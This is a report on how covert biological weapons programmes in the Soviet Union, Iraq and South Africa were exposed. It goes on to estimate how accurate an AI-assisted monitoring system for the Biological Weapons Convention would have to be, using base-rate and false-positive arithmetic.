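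The Soviet Union even took part in the confidence-building measures. According to *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991), it declared four military centres with high-containment laboratories and eight non-military centres with the highest level of containment. The United States had declared five centres at or near the highest level, one of them military, so the two declarations looked fairly similar. Anyone who checked the Soviet list against the official structure of government would have found that Biopreparat's institutes were officially civilian. The Soviet Union also voluntarily declared a military unit in Sverdlovsk, which it described as having no containment facilities.

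### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, was already notorious. In April and May 1979 dozens of people there had died of anthrax, a disease that mainly affects grazing animals. Officials blamed tainted meat. They put up posters warning against uninspected meat, burned meat they found in vehicles entering the city from the south, and vaccinated most healthy adults in the worst-hit district. These measures made the story more convincing, and some were sensible whatever the cause.

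Reports reached the Western press early in 1980, and later that year Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals published the official version. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. According to the National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified documents, they found that there had been roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

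The agencies disagreed about what this meant. According to the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, from a White House file of March 1980, most members of an intelligence committee saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department accepted that the accident involved biological warfare stocks, but saw too little evidence that the site was currently producing them. Photographs of trucks could not settle this dispute about purpose and timing.

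Outside government, scientists argued over whether there had been an accident. In 1988 two Soviet doctors came to the United States and reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. They attributed 79 of the cases to eating infected meat and 17 to skin contact. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence. Russian journalists began to question the story in 1990. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in the region in 1979, said the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause.

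The KGB confiscated the hospital records of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). They visited the city in June 1992 and August 1993. They started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, and compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and local pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their families, to find out where each victim had been in early April 1979.

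The researchers identified 77 cases, including 66 deaths. For 66 of the 77 patients they knew both a home and a workplace, and they marked on a map where each had probably spent the day. Fifty-seven had probably been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Of the remaining six, three had jobs that might have taken them there, such as driving a truck.

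Five army reservists among the victims helped to fix the date, because they lived and worked outside the strip but had attended daytime classes that began on Monday 2 April at a base inside it. Weather records from the city's airport showed a wind blowing along the strip from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. that day. Winds from that direction accounted for fewer than 2 per cent of the reports for the rest of the month. The first people fell ill two days later, and livestock died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. If bad meat had caused the outbreak, the cases would have followed where it was sold and eaten rather than the path of the wind.

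The study showed where the anthrax came from and how it spread, but could not show what the compound had been doing. Officials there told Russian reporters they had been working on a vaccine. Insiders gave contrary accounts. Kanatjan Alibekov (known in the West as Ken Alibek), a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. Zilinskas writes that the plant's main job was mass-producing pathogens for weapons, and that the military moved this work to Kazakhstan after the accident.

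### What changed when insiders talked

Western governments were poorly placed to follow up on Sverdlovsk. Davis writes that after the United States renounced biological weapons and the BWC was signed, agencies closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and lost their experts on the subject. In 1979 a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous". Davis blames what he calls nuclear blindness, the belief that only the size of a weapon's explosion matters.

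The British microbiologist David Kelly recalls in a chapter of VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002* that by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had "an impressive catalogue" of intelligence pointing to an offensive Soviet programme since 1975. The intelligence was not credible or detailed enough to persuade their leaders.

Some Soviet publications were actively misleading. The journal articles of 1980 spread the meat story, and in 1977 two retired Soviet generals published an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* accusing the Americans of working on "genetic weapons". Zilinskas reads the article as a sign of what worried Soviet planners themselves, a reading that is much easier to reach now that the programme is known. He doubts that American readers saw this at the time.

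In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He could name institutes and explain what each did, which gave analysts a framework for the intelligence they already had. Alibek, who defected in 1992, had seen more of Biopreparat than Pasechnik. He had helped receive the first Western visitors, so he could confirm that their hosts had deceived them.

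President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev. When Thatcher did so in June 1990, Gorbachev replied that "apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction", according to slides published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011). Three weeks earlier, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, had sent Gorbachev a memo about biological weapons. Internal papers released by the National Security Archive show that the foreign and defence ministers also knew of the concealment and discussed it. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior American and British officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close the programme. They failed to get it closed, but Gorbachev agreed to let them see some of the institutes.

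### The visits of 1991 to 1994

Kelly took part in all the visits that followed. The two sides first had to agree on which sites the team would see, for how long and under what conditions. These talks dragged on, which gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories, which they called *legenda*, for each institute.

In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes, chosen because Pasechnik knew them well. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that chambers built for testing aerosols and explosions served agricultural projects, and that specialised milling machines ground salt.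 The team had no chance to work through documents and had to argue about taking samples.

The visitors found equipment that did not fit their hosts' explanations, but no weapon. They could recognise the mismatch largely because Pasechnik had told them what to expect. Kelly considers such intelligence essential because the hosts gave no honest account to compare with what the team saw.

By late 1990 the Soviet Union was demanding visits in return. In December 1991 its experts toured four American sites and saw the remains of the programme Nixon had ended, including derelict filling lines and decaying bunkers. They declared that the United States had a mothballed capability. Kelly regards the claim as an obvious attempt to match Western concerns, and thinks the reciprocal visits drew attention away from the country under suspicion. But he concedes that without them the process might have stopped.

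After the Soviet Union dissolved, Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed and promised to abolish it, but more defectors reported that work was continuing. Under pressure from the United States and Britain, Russia signed a joint statement with them in September 1992, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. GAO's *U.S. and International Efforts to Ban Biological Weapons* (1992) sets out the terms. Russia would open any non-military biological site to visits at any time, and the other two countries would later accept comparable visits. A working group would arrange visits to military sites, with unrestricted access, sampling and interviews. An American arms control official warned at the time that these were visits, not inspections, and might not show whether Russia had stopped the work.

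The first test was a Russian commission of inquiry into Pasechnik's institute in November 1992. American and British observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission found nothing wrong with the current work, and the observers left frustrated.

Four more visits to Russian sites took place in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of them, the teams found signs of biological weapons activity since 1975:

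- large-scale production lines in buildings hardened against attack;
- chambers for testing aerosols;
- more containment than the current work needed;
- space for lines to fill weapons.

Two of the plants were at the same locations as other suspect organisations. The Russians defined a "site" by its legal boundaries, so visiting the building next door would have counted as another of the four permitted visits.

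The return visits did more political damage in the United States than in Russia. In February 1994 Russian experts visited two Pfizer plants, which the company allowed only after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to compromise commercial secrets, but they alarmed the American drug industry, and he believes its reaction contributed to the rejection of the BWC protocol in 2001. British officials helped Evans Medical in Liverpool prepare for a Russian visit the next month, and the company coped comfortably. The difference suggests that preparation mattered as much as what the visitors were allowed to see.

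Talks in 1994 produced rules for future visits, including a two-day limit and a requirement that both sides agree on each visit's objectives. The United States and Britain gave a confidential account of their old weapons programmes. Russia's eventual account of its own programme fell far short of what they had expected. The Russians never let the teams into the military laboratories, which Kelly considered the core of the programme. He considered Biopreparat to be at its edge.

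Russia did the most to strip the talks of substance, but by the end Washington was no longer trying very hard to save them. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators, who he says undermined the talks between 1993 and 1996 until they failed, while Yeltsin lost interest. Kelly also blames Russia for refusing to give a full account, but he describes a wider loss of will, as Western leaders had other business with Moscow that was more likely to succeed. The process ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister to the American secretary of state in April 1996, which received no reply.

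American and European programmes later gained some access that diplomacy had not, by paying to convert Biopreparat and agricultural institutes to civilian work. According to Leitenberg, this access gave assurance that the institutes were doing legitimate research. Kelly was less satisfied in 2002, pointing out that many of the old directors were still in charge and that such projects rarely revealed much about the past or proved present compliance.

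### What better monitoring could have changed

Some of the evidence on Sverdlovsk existed for months or years before anyone put it together. American analysts had satellite images and intercepts on file but did not look at them until newspaper reports prompted them to. An American research centre held the airport's wind records. Soviet publications of 1980 mentioned sick livestock to support the official claim that contaminated meat was the cause, and the villages with outbreaks were later found to lie directly downwind of Compound 19. Software that checked each rumour of an outbreak against old images, weather data and local reports might have made the official claim look doubtful within weeks. It could not have reproduced the study of 1994, because that depended on knowing where the victims had been, and the KGB had taken the records.

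Even a quick and correct answer about the accident would have revealed only one military site. Biopreparat was harder to expose because its institutes employed real scientists and did some civilian work. An analyst might have noticed that they produced few medicines for their size, but only with honest figures for staff, budgets and output, which the people running a secret programme had strong reason to falsify. The mobilisation plans and the orders from the General Staff left even less for an outsider to find. After years of spying by two capable governments, the estimate that Pasechnik corrected was still wrong by a factor of ten, and it seems unlikely that public data alone would have come closer.

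From 1990 onwards, detection was no longer the main problem, because Bush and Thatcher knew roughly what the programme was and where many of its institutes were. But they wanted Gorbachev to survive politically while Germany reunified and the Warsaw Pact dissolved, so they pressed him in private, and the first visits took place in secret. Better monitoring in the early 1980s might have given American and British leaders a stronger case when they had less to lose by making it, but it would not have given them access to the laboratories. Russia's three main military biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, 25 years after Pasechnik defected.

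## How were the Iraqi and South African programmes exposed?

Iraq is the clearest example of what data analysis can do against a covert programme. Inspectors from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had the right to enter any building they chose there, whereas Western governments knew roughly where the Soviet programme was but could not get into its military laboratories. The Security Council gave the inspectors that right in April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when it ordered the country to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. They still spent four years visiting the right buildings without proving what had happened there. They eventually established that Iraq had made biological agents in bulk, largely by comparing what it had bought with what it said it needed.

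Iraq ratified the BWC only in June 1991, according to *The Biological Weapons Programme*, a history by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that later replaced UNSCOM. By then its biological weapons programme had ended. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) describes the programme as much smaller than the country's chemical programme but the most secret of all. It grew from a small group formed in 1985 at the main chemical weapons complex. In 1988 Iraq built a dedicated production plant, Al Hakam, in the desert south-west of Baghdad. Foreign companies had helped to build the chemical complex, and its purpose had leaked out, so Iraq kept foreign contractors away from Al Hakam and ordered the plant's equipment in the names of other organisations. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also took over a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah and a civilian agricultural research centre at Al Fudaliyah.

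### Four years without proof

In April 1991 Iraq told the UN that it had no biological weapons. Before the first biological inspectors arrived that August, it removed documents from the production sites, reconfigured equipment, decontaminated and renovated buildings, and prepared cover stories. It then admitted to some military research at Salman Pak, which coalition aircraft had already bombed. It said that ten people had worked there and written ten research papers.

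Foreign intelligence gave the inspectors little help. Governments referred them to suspected sites, some supposedly underground, but the inspectors found no trace of the weapons programme at any of them. The suspected sites did not include Al Hakam, Al Dawrah or Al Fudaliyah. Coalition air forces had bombed a baby milk factory, but they had attacked only one of the five sites that the programme had used, Salman Pak, and had missed these three.

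The inspectors first saw Al Hakam in September 1991. Iraq said the plant was for peaceful products such as single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes. The inspectors noticed the air defences around it, the bunker-like buildings set far apart, how hastily Iraq had built it, and the weak business case for its products. But their samples tested negative, and the plant had so little containment that they assumed nobody could have handled dangerous organisms there. They thought Iraq might have intended it for the next stage of a weapons programme, but had no evidence that it had played a part in one. UNSCOM inspected parts of the site once in 1992 and once in 1993.

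In 1990 Iraq's weapons programme took over the Al Dawrah plant, suspended vaccine production and made botulinum toxin there. When it moved out, it left almost no sign of this work in the building. Inspectors saw that the equipment could make biological agents, but concluded that the plant was legitimate because nobody had changed its original design. In 1992 inspectors also examined the remains of biological munitions, but accepted Iraq's claim that the munitions were chemical and took no samples.

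### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

The strongest evidence came from a purchase of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories and factories grow microbes. UNSCOM had been asking the governments of Iraq's former supplier countries what their companies had sold. Its *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (April 1995) compared the imports with Iraq's account of what they were for.

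A state import agency had bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories, which use it to identify infections. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of it a year. At that rate the order would have lasted almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five years.

Iraq said that the order had been a mistake, but several details did not fit that explanation. Growth medium deteriorates quickly after opening, so hospitals normally get it in packs of a kilogram or less. These shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms and did not include the types that hospitals used most. Meanwhile, the health ministry kept buying its usual small quantities through its own import office. Those purchases included a medium that the agency had bought more than two tonnes of a few months earlier.

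UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes of the medium still in storage, but about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq said that it had sent the missing medium to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. None had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and no one had tried to resupply the hospitals, though tonnes of usable medium remained in storage. Iraq produced documents to support its account but later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

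Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, who ran biological monitoring for UNSCOM, later gave slightly different totals. According to a summary of her account in The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, Iraq imported 42 tonnes and 20 were missing. Her figures cover all Iraq's imports before 1991, while UNSCOM's cover only 1988, which probably explains the difference.

The missing medium showed that the hospital story was false, though not what Iraq had made or where. It also gave UNSCOM a reason to look harder at any plant that could have used medium by the tonne. Al Hakam's cover story was weak too. Iraq said the site was meant to be one of the world's largest single-cell protein plants, yet it could not produce a single public announcement of the project. It had falsified the paperwork for a fermenter, naming another site as the destination. The plant's lack of containment had counted in its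 favour in 1991, but the original design included costly air filtration that a feed plant would not need. When inspectors asked to see the ventilation plan for the laboratory building, Iraq said that this one page was lost.

Material accountancy may not work for biology in general, but the inspectors in Iraq could tally the growth medium used to feed the microbes. They were lucky that Iraq had bought a huge quantity abroad in a single year and had said it was for hospitals, whose needs were small and easy to estimate. The same figures would have meant much less in a country with a large vaccine industry that used tonnes of medium every year.

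A computer could have made this comparison in 1988, before Iraq filled any weapons, but nobody had put the suppliers' sales and the hospitals' consumption figures together. UNSCOM later had to request information from one government after another, and Iraq kept changing its own numbers. The arithmetic was simple, so software would have saved time mainly by collecting and matching the records, and only if the suppliers had agreed to share them.

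### Admission, defection and demolition

By the spring of 1995 the biological programme was the main unresolved issue between Iraq and UNSCOM, and Iraq badly wanted the UN to lift its oil embargo. According to UNSCOM's October 1995 report, the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, in late May that Iraq would address the biological question if it received assurances on its other weapons and saw good prospects of rejoining the international community. On 1 July Iraqi officials admitted for the first time that they had run an offensive programme and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but they still denied putting either agent into weapons.

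UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new production figures to explain the missing medium. Publishing the discrepancy in April had put pressure on Iraq, but it had also shown Iraqi officials how much medium a believable account would have to explain. Any monitoring system will face the same difficulty if its operators explain their suspicions to the state concerned.

On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, the president's son-in-law and for years the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, left Baghdad and received asylum in Jordan. Iraq had been threatening to stop cooperating at the end of the month unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions. It now withdrew the threat, accused Kamel of having hidden information from his own government, and invited Ekéus back. On 17 August it disowned the "full, final and complete" declaration it had submitted less than two weeks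 earlier. Officials now said Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents and deployed them at four locations before the war. They also revealed the roles of Al Dawrah and Al Fudaliyah.

Three days later UNSCOM collected a large cache of weapons documents from a chicken farm. Iraqi officials said a girlfriend of Kamel's had told them about the cache, but they later admitted they had invented the story. Ekéus spoke to Kamel only afterwards, when he stopped in Jordan on his way home. Iraq had therefore made its biggest admissions before UNSCOM heard anything from the defector, presumably because it expected him to talk.

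In UNSCOM's *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), the inspectors said the disclosures had confirmed what they had long believed from their own analysis. This is fair for bulk production, since they had set out their evidence in April, four months before Kamel left. But they had only suspected that Iraq had filled weapons, and they had not known that the programme used Al Dawrah and Al Fudaliyah. No purchase record had pointed to those two sites, because Iraq had borrowed buildings that already had what it needed.

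Laboratory evidence came last, and sampling worked because Iraq had by then told inspectors where to sample. UNSCOM tested the remains of munitions that Iraq had identified as biological and found DNA from the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism. In 1996 it also found elevated levels of anthrax spores in the part of Al Hakam where Iraq said it had dumped agent.

That year Iraqi workers demolished Al Hakam under UNSCOM's supervision. The job took more than a month and ended on 20 June (United Nations, 1996). The workers blew up about twenty large buildings, and they wrecked several hundred pieces of equipment and embedded them in concrete. They also destroyed about 28 tonnes of growth medium and chemical ingredients from Al Hakam and four other stores, according to UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003).

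### Powers that no treaty grants

UNSCOM could do all this because Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council had acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures on a state. UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, doubts in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that future inspectors will again be authorised to go anywhere at any time and examine whatever they consider relevant. The BWC grants no right of entry, and even the rejected protocol would have left routine visits under the host's control.

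UNSCOM also had far more resources than the BWC has ever had. It used an American U-2 spy plane and German helicopters, and by 1995 it was monitoring some 80 biological sites in Iraq with resident inspectors and a few cameras. It spent about $100 million in cash between 1991 and 1995. It estimated that governments covered two-thirds of the total cost by lending staff, aircraft and equipment, which implies a total of around $300 million for its work on all types of weapon.

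Sanctions gave Iraq a reason to answer questions. Without them, it could have refused indefinitely to discuss the growth medium, much as Russia refused to open its military laboratories. Iraq still often obstructed the inspectors. In June 1996 it denied UNSCOM access to four of the six sites that one team wanted to search for hidden weapons and documents. UNMOVIC stresses that inspections depended on unity among the permanent members of the Security Council, and that Iraq exploited every division among them.

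An AI system attached to the BWC could take over the work of comparing a country's imports with its needs. It could not send anyone to count the drums in a warehouse or force suppliers to disclose their sales, and a government could ignore its awkward questions with few consequences.

### Curveball and the laboratories that did not exist

UNSCOM never fully accounted for Iraq's biological weapons programme. Iraq had destroyed its weapons in secret in 1991 and said it had almost no records of doing so. UNSCOM (1996) judged the latest of six Iraqi declarations "not credible", partly because experts estimated from growth medium or equipment capacity that Iraq had made far more agent than it admitted. After the inspectors had left Iraq, UNSCOM (1999) reported that it could not reconcile what the country had produced with what it had destroyed, because it had no firm figures for either.

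Iraq may well have made more anthrax than it declared. A former member of the programme later told American investigators that some of the growth medium reported as lost had been used for undeclared anthrax production. But UNMOVIC eventually concluded that Iraq appeared to have destroyed all its bulk agent in 1991, and it found no evidence that the programme had resumed. The gap in the records that had exposed the programme in 1995 remained in 2002, although the programme no longer existed.

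American intelligence agencies nevertheless became more certain that Iraq had a biological weapons programme. In the late 1990s they had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. Their joint estimate of October 2002 stated that it did have them, and that its programme was larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. A presidential commission under former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman investigated the intelligence failure and reported in March 2005. In a passage quoted by the website 911plus, it found that reports of mobile production units had been key to this change. The estimate's information about these units came mainly from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. In February 2003, six weeks before the United States invaded Iraq, Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council drawings of the supposed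 units.

Curveball had invented the story. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (2004), an American-led team, investigated the engineers who would have been involved and found no evidence that Iraq had built or was developing mobile weapons laboratories. Two captured trailers, which the CIA had publicly identified as such laboratories in May 2003, were almost certainly equipment for making hydrogen.

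The Robb-Silberman commission found that the US intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons, the Arms Control Association reported. It blamed the Defense Department's human intelligence service for not trying to validate what Curveball said. According to the findings reproduced by 911plus, analysts discounted early signs that he was unstable. The commission also criticised analysts for tending to believe whatever fitted their theories.

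When Iraq failed to account for its old stocks, analysts assumed that it was hiding something again. This was a reasonable starting point, because Iraq had hidden a programme for more than four years and supported its lies with invented documents. But a country that had destroyed its weapons and kept no proof would have looked much the same. UNMOVIC observes that after 1995 Iraq increasingly had to prove that it had nothing left, which is often impossible.

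Officials also treated evidence that a laboratory design could work as evidence that the laboratory existed. In December 2002 an aide to the CIA's deputy director wrote that American contractors had confirmed or replicated the design Curveball described, and added "it works". The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg had investigated this claim and concluded that nobody had built a replica. He also concluded that the drawings Powell used were apparently all that the government had ever prepared. Even a working replica would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible.

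Better data analysis could have made the error worse. The Iraq Survey Group found that some of the engineers it investigated had worked both on the production lines at Al Hakam and on legitimate plants for purifying seed. Software that mapped connections between people and projects would have correctly linked those engineers to a former weapons site. An analyst could then have counted the engineers' past, the unexplained stocks and Iraq's dual-use factories as three separate reasons to believe Curveball. But much of that evidence went back to the programme that Iraq had ended in 1991, and none of it showed that anyone had built a mobile laboratory. The agencies needed independent evidence for that claim, but they had only a source they had not checked.

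### Project Coast

South Africa's programme was much smaller than Iraq's, and there would have been far less to find in trade records. The apartheid-era military ran it from 1981 to 1993 under the code name Project Coast. South Africa had been a member of the BWC since 1975. According to Gould's *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981-1995* (2006), the project had three aims: new irritating and incapacitating agents, covert weapons for assassinating opponents of apartheid, and protective equipment for South African troops in Angola. A military doctor, Wouter Basson, led the work and reported to a committee of senior officers.

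The military hid the laboratories behind front companies. Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, near Pretoria, did the biological work, and Delta G Scientific did the chemical work. Both looked like private businesses, which gave them an ordinary reason to hire scientists and buy supplies.

American and British officials raised the programme privately with the South African government in 1994, so foreign intelligence had learned something about it. The public learned about it mainly through investigations inside the country. In 1992 President F. W. de Klerk had ordered an inquiry into the military's covert activities, and investigators later began examining the project's finances. In January 1997 police arrested Basson on suspicion of selling ecstasy, and then found trunks full of Project Coast documents at an associate's home. The following year the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which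 was investigating apartheid-era crimes, held public hearings at which scientists from the front companies described their work.

Basson's criminal trial began in 1999 and ended with his acquittal in 2002. The verdict concerned his personal guilt and did not put the programme's existence in doubt. The fullest account of the programme, *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002), is based on evidence from the trial and numerous interviews.

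Weapons for killing one person at a time require little material, so Roodeplaat's purchases could have passed for those of any private laboratory that worked with microbes and animals. Project Coast's interest in protective equipment also gave part of the work a lawful purpose. Software might have flagged the company because it published little and had few obvious customers, but the same is true of many honest contract laboratories. In Iraq, inspectors had correctly become suspicious because of mismatched records, but the government admitted to having filled weapons only after a senior insider fled, and UNSCOM never accepted its account as complete. In South Africa, the revealing records were in the project's accounts and in Basson's trunks, where no outside monitoring system could have read them. The scientists testified in 1998, four years after the end of apartheid.

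## How accurate would a monitoring system have to be?

The Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes stayed hidden for different reasons. A system meant to do better would have to:

- find small sites as well as large ones, because Roodeplaat could pass for an ordinary private laboratory;
- infer what a site is for, because Biopreparat passed for a civilian industry;
- notice a breach in time, because UNSCOM exposed Iraq's purchase of growth medium seven years after the event, when the weapons no longer existed;
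- withstand deliberate deception, because Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on tainted meat and Iraq forged documents;
- yield evidence that others can examine, because British and American intelligence on the Soviet programme failed to persuade even those countries' own leaders in the mid-1980s.

Small sites matter more than they used to because modern biotechnology lets a programme achieve more with less space, equipment and staff. Zakaria and Naik warn that a threat could come from a network of small laboratories. A laboratory's purpose is also hard to infer. Vogel points out in *AI and bio threat assessments* that AI systems depend on quantifiable data, whereas the purpose may appear only in the director's instructions.

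How accurate a monitoring system would have to be depends largely on how many sites it covers and how few of them violate the ban.

### How many sites there are

Nobody has a complete list of the relevant laboratories. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found 69 at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest level of containment, including 18 that were still planned or under construction. It also found 57 that call themselves "BSL-3+", meaning BSL-3 with extra precautions. BWC members are asked to declare their BSL-4 laboratories in their CBM reports, but not their BSL-3+ ones.

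Other counts differ widely. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a World Health Organization count of only 43 BSL-4 laboratories and a survey that found 110. The same survey found 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, 47 per cent of them in the United States. *Mapping Biosafety Level-3 Laboratories by Publications*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched scientific papers for BSL-3 laboratories and found them in only 57 countries, according to *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*. Differences in dates and definitions may explain part of the gap, but the gap suggests that software that searches papers for laboratories could miss every laboratory in some countries.

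A monitoring system would also have to watch sites other than high-containment laboratories. Al Hakam, for example, had very little containment. A reasonable illustrative figure is therefore 10,000 sites worldwide, which is nearly three times the 3,625 BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in the larger survey but well below the 17,000 institutions that published on biology in 2022.

### Why most flags would be wrong

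The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that 5 of the 10,000 sites are in breach, which is a base rate of 0.05 per cent. Suppose also that the system flags 90 per cent of the sites in breach (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent sites (its false positive rate).

On average the system will flag 4.5 of the 5 violators. It will also flag 1 per cent of the 9,995 innocent sites, which is about 100. Of roughly 104 flags, 4.5 are right, or about 4 per cent. In general, if s is the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and b the base rate:

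share of flags that are right = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The result is so poor because innocent sites outnumber violators by about 2,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about 4.5 innocent sites. That requires a false positive rate of about 0.045 per cent, 22 times lower than in the example.

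The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions, keeping the sensitivity at 90 per cent.

| Sites watched | Sites in breach | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1% | 0.9 | 100 | 1% |
| 3,625 | 5 | 1% | 4.5 | 36 | 11% |
| 17,000 | 5 | 1% | 4.5 | 170 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.045% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50% |

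Monitoring fewer sites helps only if they include the ones violating the ban. If no site is violating it, every flag is a false alarm, and the people reviewing the flags have no direct way of knowing that.

Operators could cut the false positive rate by requiring stronger evidence before the system flags a site, but they would then usually miss more violators. If sensitivity fell to 50 per cent, the false positive rate would have to drop further, to 0.025 per cent, for half the flags to be right.

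Whether 4 per cent is good enough depends on what governments do with the flags. Any given site has a 0.05 per cent chance of being in breach before the system runs, and a flag raises that about 86-fold, to about 4 per cent. The system would be very useful to an analyst choosing where to look, because it would cut 10,000 sites to about 104 and keep nearly all the violators. But if a government published those sites as suspects, it would be accusing about 100 innocent laboratories.

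Someone would also have to follow up the flags. One run of this system would have given inspectors more than a year's work under the rejected protocol, which provided for about 90 random visits a year. Without inspectors, governments might never resolve many of the flags.

Countries with more laboratories would also get more false flags. According to the survey, the United States has about 1,650 BSL-3 laboratories. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it could expect 16 or 17 false flags even if it complied fully, while a country with ten such laboratories would probably get none. The number of flags per country would therefore mostly reflect how much biology each country does.

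### A second check

Suppose analysts check each flagged site again using different evidence, and this second check confirms 95 per cent of the real violations and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the innocent sites. About 4.3 of the 4.5 violators would remain flagged, along with about 5 of the 100 innocent sites. The share of flagged sites that are violators would rise from 4 to about 46 per cent, while the combined sensitivity would fall from 90 to 85.5 per cent.

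This makes a strong case for combining methods, but only if the errors of the two checks are independent. For example, the first check might flag laboratories that buy a lot of equipment and publish little, and the second might flag those with a lot of equipment and few known products. Both could easily flag a contract laboratory that does confidential work for drug companies, because confidentiality limits both what it publishes and what is known about its products. If the second check also flagged half of the wrongly flagged sites for this kind of reason, about 50 would remain and only 8 per cent of the flags would be right.

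Flags drawn from the same data share their errors even when different software produces them. Much of the evidence that seemed to support Curveball carried this risk because it came from a single programme. Conversely, if a government falsifies a plant's records, every check that relies on those records may clear the plant.

A site visit would be a more independent check than another search of the same database. But a sensitivity of 95 per cent is an optimistic estimate for a visit, because UN inspectors walked through Al Dawrah and concluded that it was legitimate.

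A flag that consists only of a score will not persuade a sceptical government, even if it is probably right. UNSCOM's case about the growth medium was persuasive because anyone could check the arithmetic. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, an article from the US National Defense University, argues for purpose-built systems that outsiders can audit, with people overseeing them throughout. At a minimum, a system would have to show which records led to a flag, so that others could check them.

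### How chances add up over time

A system that misses a programme this year may find it later. If the chance of detection is p each year, and each year's chance is independent of the others, the chance of detecting the programme at least once in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10 per cent, a programme has a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection in any one year. Its chance of escaping for ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of detection is about 65 per cent. A fairly weak system could therefore detect a long programme, but it would be much less likely to detect a short one. Iraq's programme lasted only about three years after work began on Al Hakam, and over three years a p of 10 per cent gives only a 27 per cent chance of detection.

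The formula overstates the chance of detection if the same weakness hides a programme every year. Suppose the system has a 20 per cent annual chance of finding half of all programmes and no chance of finding the rest, because they leave no trace in its data. The average chance in the first year is still 10 per cent, but the chance over ten years is about 45 per cent, rather than the 65 per cent the formula gives. Finding the programmes that leave no trace would require a new kind of evidence, because running the software more often on the same data would still miss them.

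False flags also accumulate over time. If innocent sites each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being falsely flagged every year, nearly 10 per cent of them, or more than 950 sites in the example, would be flagged at least once within a decade.

### What it would take to deter a government

A system might not have to catch most violators if the risk of being caught kept governments from cheating. Avenhaus (2004) explains the idea in *Applications of Inspection Games* using the example of ticket inspectors in Munich. A passenger who thinks only about money will pay the fare once the chance of meeting an inspector exceeds the fare divided by the fine.

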